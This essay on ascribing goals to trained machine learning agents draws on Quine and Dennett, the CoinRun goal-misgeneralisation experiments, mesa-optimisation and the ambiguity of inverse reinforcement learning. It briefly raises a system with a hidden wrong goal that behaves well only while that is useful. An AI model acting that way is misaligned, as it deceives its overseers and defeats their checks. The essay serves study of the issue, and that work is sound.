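# Ascribing Goals to Trained Machine Learning Systems: Quine, Dennett and the Question of Inner Representation

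## What it means to say that a trained model has a goal

A goal ascription is a statement that a system wants, aims at or is trying to bring about some state of affairs. People make such statements about one another, about animals, and now about trained models. A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. An optimisation process sets these parameters using data or reward, and programmers usually don't write a goal into the program. Engineers still say that a game-playing agent "wants" the coin, or that a chatbot "is trying to" please, and they use such statements to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

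Philosophers asked what could make goal ascriptions true, or at least reasonable, well before trained models existed. Much of the debate goes back to W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett, who both started from the world as natural science describes it and asked whether and how wants and beliefs fit into it. Trained models make the question practical, because engineers can read every parameter of a model and still disagree about what goals, if any, it has.

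### Training, policy and objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes how programmers specify an objective function, which scores what the system does, and a learning algorithm searches for parameters that score well. Typically, the parameters start at random values. The model produces some behaviour, the objective function scores it, and the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This cycle often repeats millions of times.

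Many experiments on goals use reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in an environment and receives rewards. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the usual definitions. A policy π is a rule that takes each situation to probabilities over actions; the model's parameters fix it. A reward function R gives a number to each step, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. The value of a policy is the reward it can expect to collect over time,

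V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The training objective is to make V as high as possible, averaged over the situations that occur in training.

Researchers in this field often use "reward function" and "goal" interchangeably. In the standard formalism, as *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes it, the reward function represents the agent's goal. This convention is harmless in the mathematics, but it is a further and doubtful claim that the reward function represents the finished model's goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the model's outputs no longer depend on the training objective. Deleting the reward function at that point would not change how the model acts. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* concludes that training an agent towards high reward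 does not directly imply that the agent has reward as its goal, or any goal at all.

### Four things "its goal" can mean

The phrase "the model's goal" can therefore refer to different facts. It can mean the designer's aim, which is a fact about people. It can mean the training objective, which is a fact about a piece of code and the situations on which it ran. It can also mean the outcome towards which the model's behaviour tends, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. An observer infers this objective by looking for a reward function that would make sense of the model's actions. Finally, it can mean a state inside the model that represents an outcome and steers the model's behaviour towards it.

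Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call this the mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below". A bottle cap shows why they require internal structure. A human designer optimised it to keep water in the bottle, and it does so, but the cap itself runs no search. They also note that a behavioural objective can be found for any object. Even a brick perfectly maximises a function that awards 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else. Because such an ascription always fits and never predicts anything, a good goal ascription must do more than fit the behaviour.

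### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known case in which these meanings diverge comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game with computer-generated levels, from the pixels on the screen. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, the agent reached the coin reliably.

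Then the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as skilfully as before, but it carried on to the right-hand end of the level, usually passing the coin on the way. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for something other than what it was trained for. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent acts incompetently.

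Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested how often the agent picked up the coin in 50,000 levels where it had been moved. The agent did so in 59.13% of them, but a script that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at staying alive, and they show a level in which it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy for which the coin is invisible. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than that policy, so the coin may still have had a slight influence on its behaviour.

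"Going right" is only one description of what the agent did. It might have been heading for the end wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

Part of the network also responded to the wall. The training method uses two outputs. The actor picks the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going.

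If the agent's goal is what its designers wanted, it was the coin, wherever the coin was. This aim is stipulated, since these designers had set out to produce a failure. The reward function also favoured the coin in any position, but training applied it only to levels with the coin at the end, where "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same score. The agent's behaviour tended to the right, whether or not there was a wall. The experiment does not settle what goal, if any, the agent represented. The critic's output is one candidate, but it does not choose moves and conflicts with those the actor chooses. The actor might be following a rule like "go right, and jump if anything is in the way", which specifies no destination. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate an inner optimiser.

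Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a short proof of how training can fail to settle which goal a policy pursues. Scale the rewards so that a policy's return always lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels on which pursuing the stand-in goal ("get to the end") reduces reward. A policy that pursues the stand-in perfectly loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest, so it loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore end with a policy that has the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

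In the original CoinRun set-up, α was zero. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and eliminated it by spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, after which the agent found coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a method that continually shifts training towards the levels where the current policy falls furthest short. This reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always eliminate it.

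*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers decent evidence that behaviour outside training is systematic enough to justify talk of a "different goal". Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, a kind of choice it had never faced in training. If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score per object should predict which of two objects it will reach first more often. The scores did so for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. In these small systems at least, ascribing a preference to an agent helps predict what it will do in new cases.

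### Wanting a thing under a description

A goal is directed at something, and philosophers call this feature intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of mental states to be about things, properties or states of affairs, or to stand for them. The term covers beliefs and fears as well as intentions. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, quotes a later remark of Brentano's that if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, whereas a person can think of something that does not exist. The same is true of wanting, since someone can hunt for a coin in a game level that has none.

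Believing, wanting and fearing that something is so are propositional attitudes, or attitudes to a proposition. A proposition is the sort of thing a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will need to think in terms of these attitudes to understand AI systems, with goals in place of desires. It matters a good deal whether a system believes that an earthquake has happened or has an earthquake as its goal, though the proposition is the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the difference in terms of fit. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as desired.

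Attitudes, unlike actions such as kicking, are also sensitive to how their object is described. If a man kicks his neighbour, and the neighbour is the mayor, then he kicks the mayor. But in the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses, Lois Lane believes things of Superman that she denies of Clark Kent, although they are the same man. She can likewise want to meet Superman but not Clark Kent.

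Suppose an agent is trained to reach a coin that is the only yellow object in every training level. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the yellow object will make the same moves in training, but painting the coin red could reveal the difference between their goals. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (in 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way).

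Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze, and their results contradicted the natural conclusion that the agent wanted yellow things. The network receives the screen as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in the first two. Given a choice between the yellow gem and a *green* line, many agents took the line and others took the gem, though they differed only in the random seed that fixed their starting parameters and training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by proposing that each agent had learned, more or less by chance, to detect its target through one channel or another. "Bright in the red channel" describes what many of these agents pursued better than "yellow" does, but not all of them. One preferred the green line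 to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which looks more like a preference for lines. Brown and Young found that shape tended to influence their agents' choices more than colour did.

The repainted coin is the easy case because being a coin and being yellow are different properties that happen to go together, so an experimenter can present one without the other. Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, so an experimenter can change only how he appears to Lois. To say that she wants to meet him as Superman is to make a claim about how she identifies him. Some goal ascriptions to models will likewise be claims about how the model identifies what it pursues.

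### What could justify the ascription

Quine called his starting point naturalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held that "it is within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy" that one finds out what reality is like. He used "science" broadly, to include psychology, economics and history, though he thought the word "belief" too unclear for serious scientific use. A naturalist studying a trained model can draw on its parameters, the computation they produce, its behaviour in any number of situations, and its training history. Naturalism does not allow a further fact about the model's "real" goal that philosophical insight could detect but science could not.

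An inner representation would be a fact of the permitted sort, if the notion can be made precise. *Mental Representation* (Martínez 2025) describes representations as parts of a system that stand for other things, often outside it. What a representation stands for is its content. Carrying information is not enough to make something a representation. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses that information. A represented goal would have imperative content, whose role is to get the rest of the system to make something happen. Representations come in several kinds and degrees, and Chalmers is willing to say that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal in a stretched sense.

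Successful behaviour does not always require an inner representation of the goal. Martínez gives the example of a fielder catching a ball. The fielder could work out where the ball will land and run there, or could run so that the ball always seems to move at constant velocity. The second method brings the fielder to the right place without representing it.

Which facts that science can describe would justify saying that a trained model has a certain goal? Must they include an inner representation of that goal, or can behaviour and organisation be enough?

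Abel and Ho take goals to be representations that control behaviour, but they test for them by observing behaviour from outside. If the water in a rat's maze is moved and the rat soon stops running to the old place, that is evidence of a represented goal. The CoinRun agent did badly on the equivalent test for the coin, which counts against the coin as its goal but not against reaching the right-hand end. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) starts from Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, and asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view an AI system that way.

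Current experimental work divides along the same line. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supplements behavioural tests with measurements of internal activity, partly for safety, because a system with the wrong internal goal might behave well for as long as that was useful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks do not directly encode goals. Its evidence is that a separate classifier could not tell, from the raw parameters of up to 1,000 small networks, which of two tasks each had been trained on. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to identify a goal directly from the parameters. It is weaker evidence about agents, since the small networks only sorted points into two groups and had no goal to pursue.

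## Quine on why talk of wants is useful but not science

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that nobody can get by without saying what other people believe and want, but that such statements have no place in a strict scientific account of the world. His reasons concern what a speaker does in ascribing a belief or a want, so they apply to statements about trained models as much as to statements about people.

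### Speaking for the mouse

Quine starts from two ways of reporting speech. Suppose a researcher watches the CoinRun agent and mutters, "There it goes again." Someone who quotes her directly reproduces the words, as one might report a bird call, and leaves others to decide what they meant. Someone who says that she complained about the agent missing the coin has guessed her state of mind, imagined himself in it, and said what would then come naturally to him. Quine calls this an "essentially dramatic" act. Like a performance, it can be more or less faithful, and how faithful it has to be depends on the report's purpose.

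Quine thinks ascriptions of belief and desire work the same way, except that there is usually no utterance to check them against. The speaker imagines being in the other's situation, imagines responding in words, and puts those words after "believes that" or "wants". The other creature needn't have a language. People readily say that a mouse is afraid the cat will catch it, though the words are their own.

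Anyone who plays such a role has to decide how much of the real world to include. Someone speaking for the mouse must leave out the fact that the cat is behind glass, even if they know it, but it is less clear whether they should also leave out that the cat is an animal, or somebody's pet. Quine concludes that an ascription can count as true for one purpose and false for another. He adds that often "there is just no saying" whether it is true or false, even for someone who knows all the circumstances.

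Some ascriptions are easier to test than others. "He believes there is a rabbit there" comes close to the testable claim that he would, if asked, assent to a sentence he uses the way English speakers use "There's a rabbit". For a dog, the test could be whether it is disposed to respond to rabbits differently from other things. Quine suspected that people are confident about the other ascriptions partly because they succeed with ones like these.

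### Brentano's thesis

Quine credits Brentano with the thesis that we can't make the dramatic idiom more precise by defining its terms in plainer ones, because every attempt to explain an intentional term brings in another. He credits the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm with developing the thesis.

Belief is hard to define as a disposition to assent, because a man who cannot speak still has beliefs and a liar denies what he believes. One could say that a believer would assent if he understood the question and wanted to answer truthfully, but understanding and wanting are intentional too. Wanting is similarly hard to define without mentioning belief, since an agent that wants a coin will move towards it only if it believes the coin is there.

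Quine accepted the thesis and thought one could conclude from it either that intentional idioms are indispensable and need their own independent science, or that they are baseless and a science of intention would be empty. Brentano drew the first conclusion and Quine the second. Quine argued that taking intentional talk at face value means supposing that there are facts about the right way to interpret a speaker that go beyond everything the speaker is disposed to say. He held that rival translations of a language could fit all such dispositions equally well, and he saw no reason to suppose there are further facts except that ordinary talk of meaning and belief presupposes them.

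The second moral needs this extra premise, because irreducibility alone would not support it. In *Mental States are like Diseases*, Verhaegh points out that Quine did not require each mental statement to have a translation into statements about behaviour. On Quine's view, we mostly test scientific statements against the evidence in groups, and respectable physical terms such as "absolute temperature" cannot be translated this way either. If "wants" is less respectable than "temperature", that must be because some statements about wants have nothing in the world to make them true or false.

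### Two reports of one agent

Quine responded by keeping two standards. He proposed an austere notation for "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality". It has terms for things and their traits, and it joins sentences only with devices such as "and", "not" and "all". It allows direct quotation but no clause after "believes that" or "wants", so a psychologist using it would describe only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms. He was content to keep the intentional idioms for everyday purposes and for clearing up verbal confusions.

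He excluded even the firm cases, like the one about the rabbit, reasoning that anyone who can paraphrase a statement in austere terms no longer needs the original. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that most ascriptions of belief state facts about a person's nervous system. The same form of words, however, also produces sentences that correspond to no fact. Quine's example is belief in the essential nobility of man, which may be impossible to distinguish from lip service even given all the facts about the person's nerves and behaviour.

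An austere report of the CoinRun agent might go as follows. A network with certain parameters receives a grid of colour values at each step and returns a probability for each move. Wherever the coin is, the resulting moves usually take the figure on the screen past enemies and obstacles to the right-hand end of the level, and through the end wall if it is permeable.

The dramatic report is shorter. The agent wants to get to the end of the level and isn't interested in the coin.

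If the austere report also includes the parameters and the rules of the game, anyone with a computer can work out the probability of each move in any level, tried or untried. The report then leaves out nothing physical. But the calculation has to be repeated for each level, and it doesn't show which levels would be worth trying. The report also has no word for failure, so it records only that the figure passes the coin.

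A person with no access to the parameters can use the dramatic report to guess within seconds what will happen in a new level. The report can also help them think of experiments, such as making the end wall permeable to see whether the agent stops there.

An observer who gives a dramatic report has no way to justify its wording. "The end of the level" is what a human player would say, but a human who wanted to reach the end would presumably stop on getting there, and Armstrong and colleagues' agent went on jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely. Saying that the agent believed the level continued beyond the wall would be inventing a belief to save the claim about what it wanted. The same problem arises with the maze agents. An observer who imagines looking for the target will say "yellow", because people see yellow, and would never think of "bright in the red channel", which fits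 many of those agents better. Empathy works best between creatures with similar senses and lives, and a network that receives three grids of numbers shares neither with its observer.

### Why "soluble" is respectable

Quine found the same dramatic element in statements about what would happen if things were different. If Caesar were in command in a modern war, would he use the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can seem right, because the facts don't settle whether to imagine Caesar with modern knowledge or with his own.

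Yet "soluble" looks like a statement of just this kind, since a soluble lump of sugar is one that would dissolve if it were in water. Quine thought the word perfectly respectable, because there is something in the lump for it to refer to. Sugar that has dissolved had a certain structure, and to call a dry lump soluble is to say that it has such a structure too. People used the word long before they knew any chemistry, but they already supposed that some hidden trait explained the dissolving. In rough outline, Quine paraphrased "*x* is soluble" as

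∃*y* (*Mxy* and *y* dissolves),

which means that there is something, *y*, which is like *x* in molecular structure (*M*) and which dissolves. The "would" has gone. The paraphrase fails for a substance of which no sample ever gets wet, but Quine offered it only as a sketch of how science could do without the idiom.

Quine did not consider every disposition respectable in this way. The harder it is to identify a structure behind a disposition, the more the truth of claims about it depends on a vague "other things being equal", and he recommended admitting terms for dispositions one at a time.

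Quine (1980), in his Stanford lectures *Science and Sensibilia*, applied the idea to the mind. He compared mental states to diseases, which doctors can diagnose from symptoms before anyone has found the germ. The mental state is a state of the nerves, and behaviour is its symptom. Some supposed diseases, such as the vapours, turned out to have no single cause, and Quine thought the same might be true of some supposed mental states. He doubted whether there was any such state as believing that the author of the *Iliad* was blind. A person may be disposed to answer "yes" when asked whether he was blind, and that disposition is a real state of the nerves, but it is not the belief.

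Quine's test for a genuine mental state was that a reasonably concise description of it exists in purely physiological terms, even if nobody will ever write it down. Without the requirement of concision, the test would be too easy to pass, because one could describe in full detail every stretch of every life in which someone supposedly held a given belief, and join the descriptions with "or". Similarly, a list of the complete parameters of every trained agent that people describe as wanting coins would pick out those agents without showing that they had anything in common.

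### If a goal is a disposition

If having a goal is a disposition in Quine's sense, then ascribing a goal to a system commits the speaker to some structure inside it that explains its behaviour. For a trained model this commits the speaker to very little, since the model's parameters underlie everything it does. The ascription is informative only if one structural trait explains the behaviour in many different situations, as one germ explains both a fever and a rash. If the CoinRun agent went right in two kinds of level for unrelated reasons, "it wants to get to the end" would group together behaviours that have no common cause.

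Trained models suit Quine's paraphrase unusually well. An engineer can copy a model exactly and run the copy in a situation new to the original, which no one can do with a mouse. If *M* means "has the same parameters", the paraphrase is precise but covers only one agent and its copies. To cover agents that started from different random seeds, *M* would have to specify what their parameters have in common that makes them go right, which is much harder to state.

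The structure need not be a representation. A lump of sugar dissolves because of how its molecules hold together, and no part of the lump represents dissolving. Similarly, an agent whose parameters implement the rule "go right, and jump if anything is in the way" would have a lasting structural trait that takes it to the end of the level, but none of its internal states would have to represent the end.

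A goal can be directed at something that may never happen, but a system may not have to represent that outcome to be directed at it. Place (1996) discusses a claim by Martin and Pfeifer that the usual marks of intentionality also fit plain physical dispositions. A lump of sugar that never gets wet is still soluble, so it has a disposition towards something that never happens. If Martin and Pfeifer are right, being directed at an absent outcome does not by itself show that a system represents that outcome or has a goal.

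Goals are harder to test for than solubility. Putting something in water almost always shows whether it is soluble, but what someone does depends on their beliefs as well as their wants. A thirsty man will walk away from water that he thinks is poisoned. The CoinRun agent is an easy case, because it kept moving to the right under most of the changes the experimenters made. A system that behaved well only while doing so served some other goal would be a hard case. It might have a quite definite structure, but a statement of the form "it would do such-and-such, other things being equal" would be little help in finding that structure.

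### What Quine conceded later

In *Pursuit of Truth*, three decades after *Word and Object*, Quine (1992) was friendlier to the dramatic idiom, which he now discussed under the name of empathy. He argued that no one could learn a language without it. When Martha teaches Tom to say "It's raining", she has to encourage him when he notices rain and discourage him when he doesn't. She therefore needs some grasp, spoken or not, of the thought that Tom perceives that it's raining. Talk of this kind must be about as old as language.

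Quine also found a place for belief ascriptions in the logic of science. The obstacle had been cases like Lois Lane's, where the truth of the report depends on which name it uses. He proposed to treat the clause after "believes that" as a quoted sentence, so that believing relates a creature to a string of the ascriber's own words. A cat can believe "A mouse is in there" without knowing English, because it is in a state in which the ascriber would say that sentence. On this analysis, what represents the state of affairs is a sentence in the ascriber's language, and the cat's brain need not contain a copy of it.

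Finally, Quine accepted a position that the philosopher Donald Davidson had named anomalous monism. On this view each mental event is a physical event, but no strict laws govern mental kinds. Tom may notice rain by hearing it on the roof or by seeing a wet street, and his nerves respond differently in each case. Other people's nerves differ from his. Each of these events has a complete neural description, but Quine thought it impossible to find one neural formula that covers everyone's perceptions of rain. Grouping them as perceptions of rain is irreducibly mental. *On Quine's Philosophy of Mind* (2021) reconciles these irreducible mental terms with Quine's physicalism by giving dispositions the central explanatory role in his theory of mind.

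Quine's view changed gradually. *W.V. Quine and the Pursuit of Truth* (Callaway, 1991), a review of the 1990 first edition of *Pursuit of Truth*, quotes him as seeing "good reason not to try to weave [mentalistic talk] into our scientific theory". In the revised edition, Quine wrote that a single logical language could hold both ascriptions of belief and natural science. He still objected that mental terms do not connect productively with the concepts and causal laws of natural science, but he now called them indispensable to the social sciences, which he counted as sciences in his broad use of the word.

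### Whether science can do without belief

Scientists believe theories and treat observations as reasons for believing them. If nobody can say what science is without words like "believe" and "reason", Quine has excluded from science the vocabulary needed to describe it.

Quine's answer was to describe evidence in terms of sentences, sense receptors and assent, without mentioning beliefs. On his account, a theory consists of sentences and is tested through observation sentences such as "It's raining", which speakers assent to or dissent from on the spot when their sense receptors fire in certain ways. In one of his examples, a mineralogist has a hypothesis about the composition of a pink crystal. Together with accepted chemistry, the hypothesis implies that the crystal will give off hydrogen sulphide when heated above 180°C, so he heats some and sniffs. Quine treated the question of what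 scientists ought to conclude separately, as a kind of engineering aimed at prediction.

This answer is weakest in its reliance on assent. Chisholm objected that people assent to "Rabbit" when they believe that a rabbit is present, whether or not one is. Quine replied that he tied assent to the stimulation and not to the rabbit, and he assumed that undetected lies were too rare to matter. But people also have to agree on observations, and no two people share nerve endings. Quine eventually stopped trying to define what it is for two people to receive the same stimulation. He now said that a sentence is observational for a group if its members would agree in assenting to it on witnessing the occasion, and that we judge what counts as witnessing by imagining ourselves in the witness's position. This judgment again relies on empathy, at the point where, on his account, science gets its objectivity.

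Quine could say that empathy helps people do chemistry without being part of what chemistry asserts. That seems right about chemistry, but it is harder to say about the theory of knowledge, which he wanted to make a chapter of natural science. Callaway presents the difficulty as a dilemma. The theory of knowledge studies how people come to understand the world, and Quine made prediction the test of any science. So either there can be a predictive science of understanding, contrary to what anomalous monism suggests, or the theory of knowledge is not a science.

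### Whether prediction is enough

Quine's emphasis on prediction raises a second objection. In *Pursuit of Truth* he says that prediction need not be the purpose of science, but it decides the game, as runs and outs do in baseball. A sentence earns scientific status by what it contributes to a theory that is tested by its predictions. "It wants to get to the end of the level" helps people predict what the CoinRun agent will do, so it seems that the statement should count as science by Quine's rule.

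Quine's rule does require a contribution to a theory, and a few successful guesses may not amount to that. But in a 1980 paper that Verhaegh quotes, Quine was willing to tolerate mental terms, as physicists tolerate "electron spin", provided that they add to the coherence and simplicity of a theory that observation supports as a whole. He asked only that such terms not be too far removed, too often, from any behavioural check. Whether a given mental term meets this standard must then be investigated, and the objection succeeds against any blanket exclusion.

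Predictive success less clearly justifies the *dramatic* idiom in particular. One can call Brown and Young's object scores preferences, but the scores come from counting choices, and one can predict with them without imagining being the agent. Quine could admit "prefers" in this sense to his austere vocabulary on the same terms as "soluble". Cases are harder for him when nobody has such a score and the only practical way to predict a system is to ask what it would be sensible to do in its position, given what it wants. Dennett built his account of belief and desire on such cases.

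## Why behaviour may fit many goals equally well

An observer who predicts a system's behaviour by asking what would be sensible given its goals must first find out what those goals are, and the obvious evidence is what the system does. But the same behaviour can fit several goals. Sometimes the goal is underdetermined, which means that the evidence gathered so far fits several ascriptions, but some fact would decide between them and more evidence might reveal it. A detective with two suspects is in this position. Sometimes the goal may instead be indeterminate, which means that no fact of any kind decides, just as there may be no fact about whether a borderline shade is really red or really orange.

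Quine argued that meanings, beliefs and desires are all indeterminate. Computer scientists who infer goals from behaviour have since proved results that closely resemble his, although several of them concern only underdetermination.

### Gavagai

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist working without an interpreter to translate the language of a people whom no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" on various occasions and notes whether the speaker agrees. She also has to guess which responses mean yes and no. She can do this by repeating people's remarks back to them, since they will usually agree with what they have just said.

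Suppose speakers of an unfamiliar language agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the circumstances where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". A linguist can then translate the whole remark, but she still doesn't know whether the *word* "gavagai" refers to rabbits. It might refer to undetached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages, and anyone who points at one points at the others.

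She could point at the same rabbit in the morning and in the evening and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. She would be pointing at one rabbit but two rabbit stages. But to ask the question, she needs the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "is a stage of the same animal as", people who talk about stages will give the same answers as people who talk about rabbits. She can therefore keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting her translation of other words.

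Quine's argument, in outline, runs as follows.

1. The only evidence about what speakers mean is how they behave, or would behave, in observable circumstances.
2. Rival translation manuals can fit all of this evidence and still give translations that are not equivalent in any plausible sense.
3. There is nothing more to meaning than what such behaviour could show.
4. So no fact makes one of these manuals right and the others wrong.

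Quine based his case for rival translation manuals on reflection about the kind of evidence a linguist can have, and did not produce two complete manuals. He explained that each known language comes with one established way of translating it, and that building another would mean doing the whole job again. Linguists prefer "rabbit" to "rabbit part" as the translation of a short word, because conspicuous whole things tend to have short names. Quine thought this a sensible working rule but warned against mistaking it for a law about how people speak.

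The existence of rival translation manuals would show that translation is indeterminate only if there is nothing more to meaning than behaviour reveals. Quine also believed that different theories of physics could fit every possible observation, but he did not conclude that there are no physical facts. People judge physical claims from within a theory they already accept, and he thought they could seriously call those claims true. He found no comparable background for translation. Beyond the sentences tied closely to observation, he wrote, there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

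Quine did not think the missing fact could be found in the brain. He allowed that a bilingual person has some private way of matching sentences across two languages, and that it is "somehow in his nerves". But another bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language the same way. For Quine, language is a social art that people learn from public cues, so a difference that could never show up in its use is not a difference in meaning. This is a fairly strong reason to discount inner facts about what words mean, but a weaker reason to discount inner facts about wants, because creatures do not generally learn what to want by being corrected in public.

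### From meanings to wants

Quine argues that if there were a definite fact about what speakers believe, it would settle how to translate their words. "Gavagai" would mean "rabbit" if speakers were disposed to apply it to all and only the things they believed to be rabbits. Since he holds that translation is indeterminate, he concludes that beliefs are too, and he extends this to intentional notions generally, which include wants.

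The inference can also be reversed, as Simpson points out in *Brentano y Quine*. Robert Kirk had objected that translation is not indeterminate if the translator's own language is well equipped for reporting what people say. Quine accepted this conditional but replied that Kirk had given a reason to doubt that such reports are determinate. Logic alone doesn't settle which claim to give up, so someone who is more confident that people have definite beliefs than that rival translation manuals exist can accept the conditional and reject Quine's conclusion.

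A game-playing agent has no language to translate, but an observer still has to choose words to describe what it wants. "It wants to touch the coin" and "it wants to touch an undetached part of the coin" fit everything the agent would do in any level, and it does not matter if no fact decides between them. Moving the coin, however, can help to decide whether the agent wants the coin or the end of the level. Quine held that translations have less room to diverge the more directly a sentence is tied to what speakers can observe. His argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that there is a fact about which of these two the agent pursues. It gives more reason for doubt about goals that are not closely tied to any particular behaviour, such as being fair.

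### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would get more reward. There are many such functions, a problem they call degeneracy.

The plainest case is a reward that never varies. If every step earns *c*, and the process never ends, then every policy has the value

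c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, because none does better than any other. If the agent can end the episode, as in CoinRun, a positive constant would favour staying alive, but a reward of zero still makes every policy optimal. Like the reward that a brick maximises, this one fits any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what the agent will do. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out constant rewards, but it is a heuristic, and the agent's reward could still be one that gives the observed policy a smaller advantage.

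A less obvious ambiguity comes from Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each term with a plus sign cancels the next one with a minus sign, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same.

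Suppose that Φ is 5 in a certain room and 0 everywhere else. The added reward gives the agent 5γ for entering the room, subtracts a little for each step it stays, and subtracts 5 for leaving. Once later rewards are discounted, these amounts add up to exactly zero over any visit, even though anyone reading them as a description of a goal would say that the agent likes entering the room and hates leaving it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only additions of this kind and positive rescaling of the whole reward are guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

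These results assume that the agent behaves optimally. A common alternative assumes that it is noisy, choosing better actions more often but not always. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that even then, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits some reward. The paper's method uses a convention to select one of the rewards that fit, and if the assumption about noise is wrong, that reward may not be the agent's.

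### One policy, three agents

Real agents also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore divides an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

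Suppose an agent comes to a junction where it can go left or right, and it always goes right. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What going right amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 0 | 1 | The best choice by the agent's own standard |
| Picks the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | The worst choice by the agent's own standard |
| Always goes right, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Neither better nor worse than going left |

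Someone who wanted to help the agent get what it wants would clear the right-hand path in the first case, push the agent to the left in the second, and do nothing in the third. Watching the agent for longer would not distinguish the cases, because all three pairs predict that it will go right every time.

The same construction works for any policy. A reward like the brick's, which favours whatever the policy does, reproduces the policy when the planner takes the highest immediate reward. Negating that reward and having the planner take the lowest gives the same policy, as does a planner that ignores rewards and is built to follow the policy. Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observations in more environments would not help to identify the reward.

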